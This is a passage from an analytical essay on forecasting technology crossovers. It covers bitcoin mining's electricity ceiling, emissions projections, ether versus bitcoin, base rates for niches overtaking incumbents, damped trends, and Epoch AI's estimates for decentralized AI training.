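In 2017 Big Think put yearly bitcoin mining revenue at $7.2 billion and electricity costs at about $1.5 billion. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of the world's electricity would have cost about $1.1 trillion. To pay for it, miners would have needed about 155 times as much revenue, which would have required a bitcoin price of well over $1 million instead of about $8,000. The figures needed for this calculation were published with the forecast.

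The same sum with current figures gives a much lower limit than the world's electricity supply. Miners earned 454.4 bitcoins over 144 blocks (about a day) in mid-November 2026, and only 4.4 of them came from fees, according to CoinLab's *Bitcoin mining cost and miner capitulation explained* (2026). On 25 November bitcoin traded at $59,866, according to Basis Desk's *How Bitcoin Miners Earn Grid Revenue From Curtailment* (2026). Yearly revenue is therefore

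454.4 × $59,866 × 365 = $9.93 billion

At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, this would buy 199 TWh. At 4 cents it would buy 248 TWh, and at 6 cents 165 TWh.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance publishes the best-known independent estimate of Bitcoin's electricity use. Its newest figure is about 190 TWh a year as of December 2025, up from 138 TWh in June 2024, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). That is about 0.6% of the world's electricity. *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?* (van Rooyen, 2026) still put consumption at the older figure of 138 TWh in September 2026 and described it as almost unchanged for years.

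Bitcoin cost about $89,000 in early December 2025, which put the limit at about 295 TWh. The 190 TWh that miners were using was 64% of that, close to the share that de Vries had assumed. The limit is now 199 TWh, and miners' computing power has dropped from more than 1,000 exahashes per second (an exahash is 10^18 guesses) to about 910. If their machines are about as efficient as before, they now use about 170 TWh, or 85% of the limit, which leaves little to pay for machines, buildings and staff.

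Neither number is exact. Cambridge's latest figures are preliminary and rest largely on a survey of companies with a little more than half of the network's computing power. Its separate online index assumes that miners run only profitable hardware, which partly builds in the revenue limit, so comparing the index with that limit would be circular. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, announced a revision of the index after finding that it had periodically been too high. Miners' electricity price is also uncertain, and a difference of one cent moves the limit by 30 to 50 TWh.

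CoinLab's estimates of the electricity needed to mine one bitcoin show how the limit works on individual miners.

| Machine | At 4 cents per kWh | At 6 cents | At 8 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antminer S21 XP (newest) | $27,500 | $41,300 | $55,000 |
| Antminer S21 | $35,700 | $53,500 | $71,400 |
| Antminer S19j Pro (oldest) | $60,100 | $90,200 | $120,300 |

At a bitcoin price of $59,866, the oldest machine loses money even with very cheap power, while the newest makes money at all three power prices. When owners switch off old machines, miners find blocks more slowly, and the network lowers the difficulty. On 14 November it cut the difficulty by 9.13%, which gives the remaining miners about 10% more coins for the same work (NewsBTC, *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room*, 2026). This was the third cut of more than 9% in 2026.

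Some miners have left mining for other work. ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) describes large mining companies signing contracts worth billions of dollars to house AI computers on their sites. In Cambridge's survey, though, only about 10% of miners had used some of their power for AI or similar computing.

Miners can exceed the limit for short periods. Some may run at a loss because they expect the coin's price to rise, and others may have fixed power contracts and no better use for the electricity. Because the limit changes with the coin's price, forecasters can't use it to predict how much electricity miners will use in 2035, but they can work out how high the price would have to be for a forecast to come true.

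### Adoption curves and bitcoin's emissions

Camilo Mora and colleagues used a more elaborate method in a paper published in *Nature Climate Change* in October 2018. They estimated that bitcoin's use caused 69 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2017, when it handled about 0.03% of the world's 314 billion cashless payments. They assumed that its share of payments would grow along the adoption curves of other widely used technologies, and that its emissions would grow with it. Bitcoin alone would then emit enough to warm the planet by more than 2°C within 16 years if it spread at the average rate of those technologies, 22 years at the slowest rate, or 11 years at the fastest.

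Mora and colleagues avoided one mistake of the 2017 forecast by using S-curves instead of constant growth, but their method had worse problems. They introduced survivorship bias by taking their curves from technologies that had become widespread, which amounted to assuming that bitcoin would succeed. They also set the ceiling at the number of cashless payments made worldwide each year. That is more than a thousand times what bitcoin can process without a redesign, which is roughly seven transactions a second, or about 220 million a year.

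Emissions also don't grow in proportion to the number of payments. A block takes about the same amount of computing whether it contains one transaction or thousands, and for this reason the IEA's 2019 commentary *Bitcoin energy use* calls per-transaction comparisons meaningless. Miners use more electricity when their revenue rises, which happens mostly when the price of bitcoin rises.

Several replies appeared in the same journal in 2019. Eric Masanet and colleagues, who included Koomey, objected to the assumed adoption rates, the inclusion of old, inefficient machines, and the outdated figures for the carbon emissions of electricity. They recalculated the 2017 emissions as about 16 million tonnes, less than a quarter of the original figure. Nicolas Houy applied the revenue limit and found that many of the machines in the original calculation would have lost money, so miners would not have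 run them. Mora and colleagues defended their conclusion in a response.

The projection by Mora and colleagues was conditional, and its dates run from 2028 to 2039, so it has not strictly been proved wrong. But bitcoin's emissions are far below the projected path. Cambridge's preliminary estimate for December 2025 is 48 million tonnes a year, less than the 69 million that Mora and colleagues gave for 2017. Thirty years at 48 million tonnes would add about 1.4 billion tonnes, while it would take on the order of 1,000 billion to push the world past 2°C. Emissions have still grown several-fold since 2019, when the IEA estimated them at 10 to 20 million tonnes a year.

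Cryptocurrencies can also change their design. Ethereum, which used about a third as much electricity as bitcoin in 2019, abolished mining in September 2022. Its users now secure the network by depositing coins as collateral, and its electricity use fell by more than 99%. Nobody could have predicted that fall by fitting an adoption curve to Ethereum's earlier growth.

### Ether against bitcoin

Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, is the second-largest cryptocurrency. Its supporters call the moment when its total market value passes bitcoin's the "flippening". Many of them expected it in 2017. Ether's market value rose from about 4.5% of bitcoin's at the start of that year to more than 80% by mid-June. Olaf Carlson-Wee, who ran the cryptocurrency fund Polychain Capital, predicted that year that ether could pass bitcoin by the end of 2018.

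The crossover formula would have given a much earlier date. Ether's value relative to bitcoin's had risen about 18-fold in five and a half months and needed to rise by only another factor of 1.2, which would have taken less than two weeks at the same pace. Instead, ether fell back, and June 2017 is still the closest it has come to overtaking bitcoin. It recovered to about half of bitcoin's value in late 2021.

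On 25 November 2026 ether cost $1,682. With about 121 million coins in existence, its total value was roughly $200 billion. Bitcoin's was $1.2 trillion, about 5.9 times as much.

Trends in market prices are weaker evidence of future growth than trends in production. A solar company that has built factories will probably use them next year, so this year's growth is some guide to next year's. Market prices, by contrast, already reflect most of what investors expect. If investors were confident that ether was about to pass bitcoin, they would buy ether immediately and the gap would close.

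The random walk from Farmer and Lafond's method, with the drift set to zero, is a better starting point for the flippening. Suppose the logarithm of ether's value relative to bitcoin's changes each year by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.6. The total change over five years then has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √5 = 1.34. To catch up, ether needs a gain of ln(5.9) = 1.77, or 1.32 standard deviations, so it has a 9% chance of being ahead after five years. After ten years the chance is 17%.

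The chance that ether passes bitcoin at some point is 19% within five years and 35% within ten, about twice the chance that it is ahead at the end of the period. If their relative price follows a random walk with no trend, then once ether catches up, it is equally likely to be ahead or behind at any later date, so half of the paths that cross have fallen back by the end. The percentages depend on the assumed 0.6, but the doubling doesn't.

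### Goodwill and revenue as ceilings

Bitcoin and volunteer computing both grew fast early on and had ceilings far below what forecasters expected, but the ceilings behave differently. Nobody can calculate the size of a volunteer network in advance, because it depends on how many people hear about it, how many of those care, and how long they keep paying for it. Anderson's estimate was thousands of times too high, and Folding@home's network then grew more than 30-fold because of an event unrelated to computing.

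The cost of volunteering explains part of the difference in scale. At its peak, Folding@home used about 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million processor cores. If each graphics chip drew 200 watts and each core 10, the network used about 100 megawatts. A year of that use at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour would have cost volunteers about $140 million, and they would have received nothing in return. Bitcoin miners earn about 70 times that amount a year, though many are now losing money.

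Payment also makes people slower to leave. A volunteer can easily stop and saves money by doing so. A miner has already bought machines that can only mine, and profits from running them as long as the coins they earn are worth more than the electricity they use. Bitcoin's price fell by about a third between early December 2025 and late November 2026, but the network's computing power fell by only about a tenth.

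Bitcoin's ceiling also depends partly on a known schedule, because the number of new coins in each block halves about every four years. The number fell from 6.25 to 3.125 in April 2024 and will fall again in 2028. If the price and fees are then the same as in November 2026, the revenue limit at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour will drop from 199 TWh to about 100, roughly half what miners used in December 2025. Mining could keep growing only if the price rose or users paid far higher fees.

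## How often niches overtake, and how well forecasters have called it

To judge whether a niche will overtake an established technology, a forecaster needs a base rate, the share of similar niches that did so. Calculating it requires counting failures as well as successes, and hardly anyone records the failures. Governments publish yearly figures for solar power because it became large enough to matter. A product that sells a few thousand units and disappears may leave some press articles but no data.

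### The missing failures

To select the 120 mature technologies used in the backtest described earlier, Wagenvoort started with 1,362 data series on 339 technologies and removed most of them in steps.

| Requirement | Series left | Technologies left |
|---|---|---|
| None (original collection) | 1,362 | 339 |
| At least 10 observations | 958 | 290 |
| Data that reach 80% of the estimated ceiling | 668 | 216 |
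| At least five observations below 35% of the ceiling | 457 | 155 |
| One series per technology | 155 | 155 |
| No poor data, false ceilings or non-technologies | 121 | 121 |
| No near-duplicates | 120 | 120 |

The 120 out of 339 is not a 35% success rate, because some technologies were excluded for reasons other than failure. The 80% requirement removed 74, some because they were still growing. Satellite launches and carbon capture met that requirement but were excluded later because their data showed no real sign of levelling off. Another 61 were excluded because nobody had recorded their early years.

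A technology could also stay in the set without beating a rival, because it only had to approach its own ceiling, however low that was. Wagenvoort cut off the years in which a technology declined, which removed 6,409 of the initial 56,014 observations. The set therefore counts sailing ships up to 1889, telegraphs up to 1942 and the insecticide DDT up to 1965 as completed S-curves, even though sailing ships then lost to steam.

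The original 1,362 series were also a selection, because they came from databases that, as Wagenvoort acknowledges, concentrate on successful technologies. This survivorship bias can greatly inflate the apparent success rate. Suppose 1,000 niches start and 50 succeed, and statisticians record 40 of the successes but only 20 of the 950 failures. The database would then show 40 successes among 60 niches, or 67%, when the true rate is 5%. A larger database compiled the same way would not reduce the bias.

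### Seventeen substitutions

The most optimistic claim about niches comes from Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. John Fisher and Robert Pry, who worked at General Electric, studied cases in which a new product replaced an old one that did the same job. Their model says that

ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *r*(*t* − *t*₀)

where *f* is the new product's share of the combined market, *r* is a constant and *t*₀ is the date at which the share reaches half. With only two rivals, *f*/(1 − *f*) is the niche's size divided by the incumbent's, which is the gap turned upside down. The model therefore assumes that the gap shrinks by the same factor every year, and solving it for the time until *f* is one half gives the crossover formula from the first section. The difference is that Fisher and Pry applied it to shares, which can't exceed 100%, so the niche's own growth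 slows as it fills the market.

They fitted the model to 17 substitutions, including detergent for soap, margarine for butter and synthetic for natural rubber. The fastest, detergent in Japan, took about eight years to go from 10% to 90% of the market, and the slowest, such as rubber, took nearly 60. At those speeds, a technology with 3% of a market would reach half of it in six to 46 years.

All 17 substitutions fitted a logistic curve well, and Fisher and Pry concluded that once a substitution has progressed a few percent, it will run to completion along the same curve. But the fits test only whether substitutions visibly under way follow that curve. To test their conclusion, Fisher and Pry would have needed a list of every product that ever reached a few percent of a market, including the ones that stopped there.

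At most 14 of the 17 substitutions ran to completion and were not later reversed. American margarine passed butter in the late 1950s, but butter regained the lead in the mid-2000s. Synthetic rubber reached about 70% of world use in the late 1970s and has since fallen to little more than half, partly because radial tyres need more natural rubber. Fisher and Pry expected plastics to reach the halfway point in replacing metal in cars around 1981, but plastics still make up only around a tenth of a car's weight.

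A niche can overtake its incumbent without fully replacing it, as margarine and synthetic rubber did, so up to 16 of the 17 niches drew level with their incumbent at some point. This rate is high, but the cases were chosen because the substitution was already obvious.

Nuclear power and e-books are clear exceptions from outside the list. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity rose far beyond a few percent, to about 17% in the mid-1990s, but is about 9% today. E-books stalled at about a fifth of American trade publishers' revenue.

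### Technologies on the hype cycle

Tallies based on the hype cycle come closer to counting failures, because the consulting firm Gartner listed the technologies before their fate was known. Gartner has published this chart every year since 1995. It places emerging technologies on a five-stage curve, along which publicity rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", collapses into a "trough of disillusionment", and then recovers until the technology is in general use. Gartner places a technology in the last stage, the "plateau of productivity", once about a fifth of its intended users have adopted it.

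In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed past hype cycle charts. According to a passage that Virgin Media Business quotes, more than 200 technologies had appeared on them, but only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had travelled the whole curve. If a handful means four or five, that is about 2%.

In August 2024 The Economist extended Mullany's work and found a higher figure. Perhaps a fifth of technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Six in ten of the technologies that fell into the trough never recovered.

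Both figures count only technologies that followed Gartner's path, so neither is a failure rate. The Economist notes that many others became widely used without any boom and bust. The smartphone is one example. Gerard, a critic of the chart, points out that the smartphone first appeared on it in 2006, already on the way up from the trough, and had never been shown at the peak. Gerard also notes that some technologies vanish from later editions. A technology may vanish because it failed, because it succeeded and stopped being news, or because Gartner renamed it, and anyone tallying outcomes has to guess which.

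Dahlen's *The Peak of Inflated Expectations is not the finish line* (2025) reports that 31% of technologies at the peak ever reach mainstream adoption, and that those that do take seven years or more. Another Dahlen post that month reports that 18% of all tracked technologies reach adoption, and that a typical technology stays on the chart for only a year and a half. These numbers are similar to The Economist's but deserve less weight, because Dahlen doesn't explain how the 31% was counted.

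*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), however, cites a study of 151 technologies as showing that most pass through all five stages of the hype cycle. That study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* by Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, used Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017 to calculate six indexes for comparing technologies. If successful technologies take 11 years or more from their first appearance to adoption, as Dahlen says, few could have completed the cycle in that period. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also searched Gartner's reports for evidence of the cycle and found inconsistencies.

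A technology can complete the hype cycle without overtaking an established one. Hype-cycle tallies count 3D printing and cloud computing as the same outcome, but 3D printing, one of the few successes Mullany counts, accounts for around a tenth of a percent of world manufacturing. Companies' spending on cloud computing passed their spending on equipment for their own data centres in 2019.

### Overtaking in performance

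Some researchers have counted how often new technologies become better than old ones, which is different from outselling them. In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2011) followed 36 technologies in seven markets, including computer memory, printers and lighting. They compared each new technology with the dominant one on the feature that mattered most to buyers, such as printer resolution.

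Sood and Tellis tested a popular theory of the business scholar Clayton Christensen, in which a cheap, inferior product starts at the bottom of the market, improves, and ruins the established firms. They found that technologies that started out worse than the dominant one rarely disrupted established firms, and that starting out worse lowered the chance of disruption. Such technologies were also no cheaper than the older ones, and established firms introduced them as often as newcomers did.

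Performance crossovers also tended not to last. A new technology could pass an old one, fall behind and pass it again, and many rivals coexisted for years without either winning. One reason is that performance improves in jumps. A later study by Sood and colleagues modelled this with a method called "step and wait", in which performance stays flat for some time and then jumps. Tsai and colleagues report that this method predicted the last five years of data for 25 technologies better than the standard curves did. When two rivals improve in jumps, the one that jumped last is often ahead, and a smooth trend line fitted to either will give a misleading crossover date.

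King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, went back to the 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had used to support the theory. They asked industry experts whether each case met four conditions:

- the established firms were steadily improving their products
- those improvements went beyond what customers needed
- the firms were able to respond to the newcomer but failed to
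- the firms struggled as a result

Only seven of the 77 cases, or 9%, met all four.

The 9% measures how well famous cases fit a theory, though people sometimes quote it as the success rate of disruptive newcomers. Christensen chose the cases because something dramatic seemed to have happened, so the sample includes few newcomers that failed unnoticed. Many of the other 70 newcomers did well for reasons the theory leaves out, such as a change in the law or a cheaper way of making the product. For crossover forecasts, the study mainly shows that when experts look closely at a well-known story of overtaking, they often find that it had a different cause or that the incumbent survived.

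### Companies that keep growing

The best counts of sustained growth concern companies rather than technologies. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, 2016) compiles growth rates for large companies over many decades so that investors can check a forecast against what happened to similar companies. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this the "outside view", as opposed to the "inside view" that people form from the details of the case at hand.

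The sample was the world's 1,000 largest companies by market value since 1950, according to the investment site TheFinance.sg. Of those that started with revenue below $325 million, in 2015 dollars, 18.1% grew by more than 20% a year for ten years. Of those that started between $1.25 billion and $2 billion, 3.0% did. The Smart Investor adds that no company starting at $50 billion did.

A company growing 20% a year multiplies its revenue by 6.2 in a decade. In that time it would catch an incumbent growing 2% a year that started about five times as large. Catching one that started 100 times as large would take 28 years. A company that starts with $300 million in revenue would have about $1.9 billion after ten years, which puts it in the group where 3.0% of companies sustain 20% growth for a decade. If the second decade were independent of the first, the chance of growing that fast in both would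 be 18.1% × 3.0%, or about one in 180. Even 20 years of such growth would close the gap only with an incumbent that started up to 26 times as large.

The true chance is probably somewhat higher than one in 180. A company that has grown quickly for ten years may be better run than others of its size, and a company can average 20% over two decades without reaching 20% in each one. Exceptions also occur among the largest companies. Amazon's revenue grew 28% a year from 2016 to 2021, from $136 billion to about $470 billion, although as of 2016 Mauboussin had found no company above $100 billion that had kept growing even at a mid-teens rate.

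These figures probably overstate how fast small companies grow. A company with under $325 million in revenue could be among the world's 1,000 most valuable only if investors already expected it to grow, and companies that failed within the decade are left out because they have no ten-year growth rate. Mauboussin also grouped companies by size alone, without testing whether another grouping would predict better.

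A technology can keep growing after a company that sells it stops expanding, because competitors can grow instead. Solar power grew 27% a year for a decade while several of its leading producers went bankrupt. Like companies, technologies should be less likely to grow rapidly as they get larger, but the percentages for companies may be too low for technologies.

### What the counts allow

The table puts the counts side by side, with the question that each one answers.

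| Source | Count | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher and Pry | 17 of 17 | Do obvious substitutions follow a logistic curve? |
| Mullany | A handful of more than 200 | How many technologies travel the whole hype cycle? |
| The Economist | About one in five | The same, with data to 2024 |
| The Economist | Four in ten | How many of those in the trough recover? |
| Dahlen | 31% | How many at the peak of publicity reach mainstream use? |
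| Sood and Tellis | "Rarely", among 36 technologies | How often do technologies that start out worse disrupt established firms? |
| King and Baatartogtokh | 7 of 77 | How many famous disruptions fit the theory? |
| Adner and Kapoor | 7 of 10 | How many new lithography generations took over? |
| Mauboussin | 18.1%, falling to 0 with size | How many companies grow over 20% a year for ten years? |

None of them measures how many niches of a given size and growth rate went on to overtake, which is what a crossover forecaster needs to know. They can still set rough limits if the forecaster compares niches of the same starting size. A niche with 0.1% of a market has to pass 1% and then 10% before it can overtake, and it can fail at each stage, so its chance of overtaking can't be higher than that of a similar niche that has already reached 10%.

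For technologies starting **from 0.1%**, the hype-cycle tallies fit best, since most technologies on the chart have few users when they first appear. They suggest that between 2% and a little over 20% reach wide use, and some of those will stall well short of the incumbent, as 3D printing has. The lithography figure is much higher, at seven out of ten from the first sale, but each new tool there was a direct replacement for the old one. The chance is more likely to be in the low end of the range for a much-publicised technology that has yet to find buyers, and could be above half for a direct replacement that the industry has planned jointly.

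**From 1%.** No count of how often niches overtake starts at this size, so the chance can only be placed between those for 0.1% and 10%, a very wide range. Mauboussin's data on companies is a reason to keep the estimate low when a niche is expected to close a hundredfold gap through decades of rapid growth. But Jakhmola and colleagues found that growth in wind and solar power became steadier once a country passed about 1%, so a niche at this size is at least past the most erratic stage.

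Based on Fisher and Pry's list, a niche with 10% of a market has up to a 16 in 17 chance of catching up with the established technology, but the list covers cases where the outcome was already fairly clear. Nuclear power and e-books both stalled above 10%. Nobody has listed all the niches that reached this share, so the counts give only an upper limit on the chance. It is reasonable to think that most direct replacements with 10% of a market and rapid growth go on to overtake, and that the odds are much worse for products that suit only some buyers.

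A niche's type affects the estimate at least as much as its size does. If one forecaster classes a niche as a direct replacement and another classes it as a hyped technology, their estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more before either considers its growth.

### Marchetti's energy forecasts

The most ambitious use of Fisher and Pry's model was a forecast of the world's energy supply. Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as products competing for one market. In *Primary Energy Substitution Models* (1975), he said the model was meant for forecasting and for checking whether the goals of energy research programmes were realistic.

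Marchetti and his colleague Nebojsa Nakicenovic extended Fisher and Pry's method from two competitors to several. New sources gain share and old ones lose it along logistic curves. The exception is the oldest source that is still growing, which gets whatever share the others leave. Its growth therefore slows, and its share peaks and then falls as newer sources expand. The model needs only two numbers for each source, a starting point and a speed.

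By the late 1970s, these curves had closely matched more than a century of world data, through two world wars and a depression. Marchetti and Nakicenovic extended them and expected coal to keep declining, supplying only around a tenth of the world's energy early in the 21st century. They expected natural gas to pass coal before the end of the 20th century and go on to supply more than half of the total, and nuclear power to keep gaining share.

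The forecast soon failed. From the 1970s onward, the fuels' shares left the predicted curves and almost levelled off. Today coal supplies a little over a quarter of the world's energy and natural gas a little under a quarter, so gas still hasn't overtaken coal. Nuclear power reached about 6% around 2000 and has since fallen to about 4%, the kind of reversal that Fisher and Pry's claim ruled out.

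The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 made governments wary of burning oil and gas in power stations. Reactors became more expensive, and after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl many countries stopped ordering them. After 2000, China's coal use roughly tripled in little more than a decade. None of these changes appeared in the old data, so a model whose only input was past shares could not account for them.

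The case shows that a close fit to past data can be weaker evidence of a law than it seems. The model agreed closely with a century of data, but most of that century contained only two large substitutions, coal for wood and then oil for coal, so the model had in effect passed only two tests. The forecast also depended on incumbents declining on schedule, and coal grew instead. The IEA's solar scenarios made the opposite mistake by assuming that additions of solar capacity would stop growing.

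### Which forecasting methods have done best

Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, collected forecasts of new markets from the American business press, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. In *Megamistakes* (1989) he judged that only about one in five had come true. The failed forecasts were mostly too optimistic. Forecasters were impressed by what a technology could do and gave too little thought to whether customers would pay more for it than for what they already had. Schnaars found that forecasters did better when they looked at costs and benefits and assumed that the future would be fairly similar to the present.

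Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared methods more systematically in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They checked old forecasts against what happened and tested nine features that might explain their accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had statistically significant effects. Quantitative methods, such as extending trends, gave more accurate forecasts than judgement did, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

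Their most useful result for crossover forecasts is that quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while expert forecasts were the most likely to describe events that did happen. A crossover forecast has to get both the event and the date right. Extending two trends gives a date even for a niche that has no chance of overtaking, so expert judgement seems to help in choosing which niches are worth the calculation.

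Schnaars found far too much optimism, while the later study by Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. The source of the forecasts may explain part of the difference, since magazines prefer to print exciting predictions. Survivorship bias affects the forecasting record too, because a forecast of an event that never happens has no date to compare and so drops out of any calculation of how early or late forecasts were.

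Tsai and colleagues reviewed how well researchers have tested methods for extending trends. They began with 5,498 search results and read 327 articles in full. Only 25 described their methods and data clearly and tested their forecasts on held-back data. Most of the 25 concern the performance of technologies or the number of patents, because the review left out studies of adoption.

No method was best across the 25 studies. On patents for lasers and similar light sources, the statistical method ARIMA beat the Bass curve. On fuel-cell patents, the Gompertz curve beat the logistic. In a comparison of 62 technologies, cumulative production predicted prices better than the passage of time did over long periods. Several studies tested a method that the researchers had just invented, and the new method usually won, probably more because of which results researchers publish than because the new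 methods were better.

A team led by Zhang used equations that biologists developed for competing species to model pairs of technologies in which each one's progress depends on the other's. The pairs were aircraft and their engines, and skyscrapers and the concrete they are made of. For both pairs, the equations predicted the years held back from the fitting better than either a logistic curve or constant exponential growth fitted to one technology alone. This is relevant to crossovers because most crossover forecasts treat the two trends as if neither affected the other. However, the technologies in these pairs support each other, whereas a niche and an incumbent compete.

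### Trends that fade

The largest tests of forecasting methods are the M-competitions, which the researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982. Entrants receive thousands of data series, mostly from business and economics, and forecast values that the organisers hold back. Across several rounds, forecasts have been more accurate when they assume that a trend will fade over time instead of continuing at full strength.

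Forecasters call this a damped trend. An ordinary trend forecast adds the same amount *b* for every step ahead. A damped one multiplies the amount by a number *φ* slightly below 1 at every step, so that after *n* steps it has added

*b*(*φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*ⁿ)

The total that the trend adds never exceeds *bφ*/(1 − *φ*), however far ahead the forecast goes. With *φ* at 0.9, this limit is nine times *b*.

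The fourth competition, in 2018, had 100,000 series, of which 23,000 were yearly. On the yearly series, which were forecast up to six years ahead, the standard method of extending a trend had an average error of 16.4%, the same as a forecast of no change. Damping the trend, so that it faded over the forecast period, reduced the error to 15.2%.

Crossover forecasters can damp their trends in the same way, by shrinking the niche's advantage in log growth each year. The table shows the results for the invented niche, which grows 40% a year against the incumbent's 2%. The columns correspond roughly to starting shares of 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

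| Yearly fading of the niche's advantage | Gap of 10 | Gap of 100 | Gap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 years | 15 years | 22 years |
| 2% (*φ* = 0.98) | 8 | 17 | 29 |
| 5% (*φ* = 0.95) | 9 | 28 | Never |
| 10% (*φ* = 0.9) | 16 | Never | Never |
| 20% (*φ* = 0.8) | Never | Never | Never |

Forecasting software usually keeps *φ* between 0.8 and 0.98, so all these rows use ordinary settings. A niche with a gap of 10 overtakes under most of them, but one with a gap of 1,000 overtakes only if its advantage hardly fades. This is a mathematical reason to treat different starting sizes separately, which the historical counts also suggest.

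Damping would have improved the 2015 forecast of when solar power would overtake nuclear. The plain formula gave 5.6 years, but it actually took about ten. If solar's growth advantage is assumed to shrink by 10% a year, the forecast becomes 9.2 years. But a rate of 5% gives 6.8 years, and at 20% solar never catches up. A forecaster in 2015 had no good way to choose among these rates, because a few years of data are as little help in estimating the rate as in estimating the ceiling.

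The competitions are also a limited guide to crossover forecasts. Their six-year horizon is short for a niche with a large gap to close. Most of the series track things like sales and employment, not new technologies, and the best amount of damping for them may be too strong for a niche early in its S-curve. Forecasts that slow growth too early can miss badly, as the wind and solar backtest showed. The competitions support some damping by default, but they don't establish how much.

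### A crowd against extrapolation

People can also beat a trend line by knowing things that aren't in the data. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, tested this with Foretell, a website where volunteers made forecasts. CSET compared the volunteers' average forecast with an automatic extension of past data on 16 questions, including trade between the United States and China, visas for Chinese nationals and military spending on AI.

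To compare such different quantities, CSET divided each error by the width of the 95% confidence interval around the extended trend. For trade between the two countries in 2020, the extended trend gave $635 billion, the crowd forecast $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. The interval was $151 billion wide, so the crowd's scaled error was 0.3 and the trend's was 0.5.

Across the 16 questions, the crowd's average error was 0.34 and the trend's was 0.56. The crowd was clearly closer on eight questions and the trend on three. CSET called the other five ties because the errors differed by less than 0.1. Twelve of the 16 results departed from the extended trend by at least 30% of the interval.

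The crowd's lead over the trend could be due to chance. If the two were equally good, the crowd would still win at least eight of 11 decided questions about 11% of the time. CSET advises caution because the sample is small, the questions covered periods of different lengths, and some stayed open while part of the answer was becoming known. Recalculating some of the last group with earlier forecasts made a negligible difference.

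The statistical baseline was also fairly weak. CSET extended the data with a version of exponential smoothing whose trend doesn't fade, a kind that did no better than a no-change forecast on yearly data in the 2018 competition. A damped trend might have narrowed the gap. The test also ran through the pandemic, when people who read the news could see that trade and travel would depart from their old trends, but the formula used only past data.

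The crowd's worst forecasts were about technology. It expected the Pentagon's contracts and grants for AI to rise well above the trend, but they came in below it. It also expected funding for facial recognition companies and media controversy over the technology to continue their earlier trends, but both fell sharply. On these questions the volunteers, like the forecasters Schnaars studied, overestimated the growth of a much-discussed technology.

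## Crossover forecasts about AI computing power and revenue

AI companies grow so quickly that forecasts about them can be checked within months. Epoch AI has published several crossover forecasts about the industry. The one with the widest gap concerns decentralized training, in which people train an AI model on computers spread across the internet.

### Training over the internet

Developers normally train a large model in one data centre, or in a few linked by private cables. Startups such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research instead pool chips from many owners and connect them over the ordinary internet. Whether this can work at scale matters to governments because many proposals for regulating AI assume that officials can find the largest training runs by watching the largest data centres.

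Slow connections are the main technical obstacle to training a model over the internet. A model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. In the simplest method, every machine keeps a full copy of the model, trains on its own share of the data, and exchanges adjustments with the others after every batch. Epoch AI calculated that for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take eight days over a typical home connection. Training needed about 235,000 exchanges, so it would have taken about 5,000 years.

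Researchers have found ways to send far less data between machines during decentralized training. With a method called DiLoCo, each machine can take up to 500 training steps before exchanging data, and the model ends up only slightly worse. Machines can also round off the numbers they send, or send only the largest adjustments. Pluralis splits the model so that no machine holds all of it. These methods waste some computing power. Going from one DiLoCo machine to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation. If that pattern continues, 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to train an equally good model. Epoch still concluded that connections won't limit decentralized training soon, and that gathering enough chips is the harder problem.

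The computation used in the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, which Epoch put at about 20-fold a year. Ordinary runs were 1,000 times bigger and growing 5-fold a year. At those rates, decentralized runs would catch up in the five and a half years quoted in the first section, in mid-2031, so Epoch did not expect a crossover this decade. The date is sensitive to the growth rate. If the 600,000-fold growth took five full years, the yearly factor was 14 instead of 20, and the crossover would take six and a half years. The sixfold waste would add more than another year at Epoch's rates.

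### How far could such networks grow?

Ordinary training would keep growing while decentralized training caught up. At 5-fold growth a year, it would become 7,000 times larger in five and a half years, so decentralized runs would have to grow about 7 million-fold to match it. Even if the crossover took only the five years that the rounded rates imply, they would have to grow 3 million-fold.

Epoch compared this with three pools of computing power. The first was the world's stock of AI chips, equivalent to 15.7 million Nvidia H100s. The largest data centre had about 300,000, so a network with 2% of the world's chips could match it. But nobody knows how many idle chips their owners would lend, and Epoch didn't turn this into an estimate. The other two pools were Folding@home at its peak and the machines that mine bitcoin, which would cost about $30 billion to replace. Epoch judged that this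 would buy a data centre drawing about a gigawatt.

| Ceiling | Computation in one run | Growth from late 2025 | Time to get there at 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home's peak, for 100 days | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | About 50-fold | 1.3 years |
| Bitcoin's $30 billion, spent on AI chips | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | About 5,000-fold | 2.8 years |
| Level needed for the crossover | | About 7 million-fold | More than 5 years |

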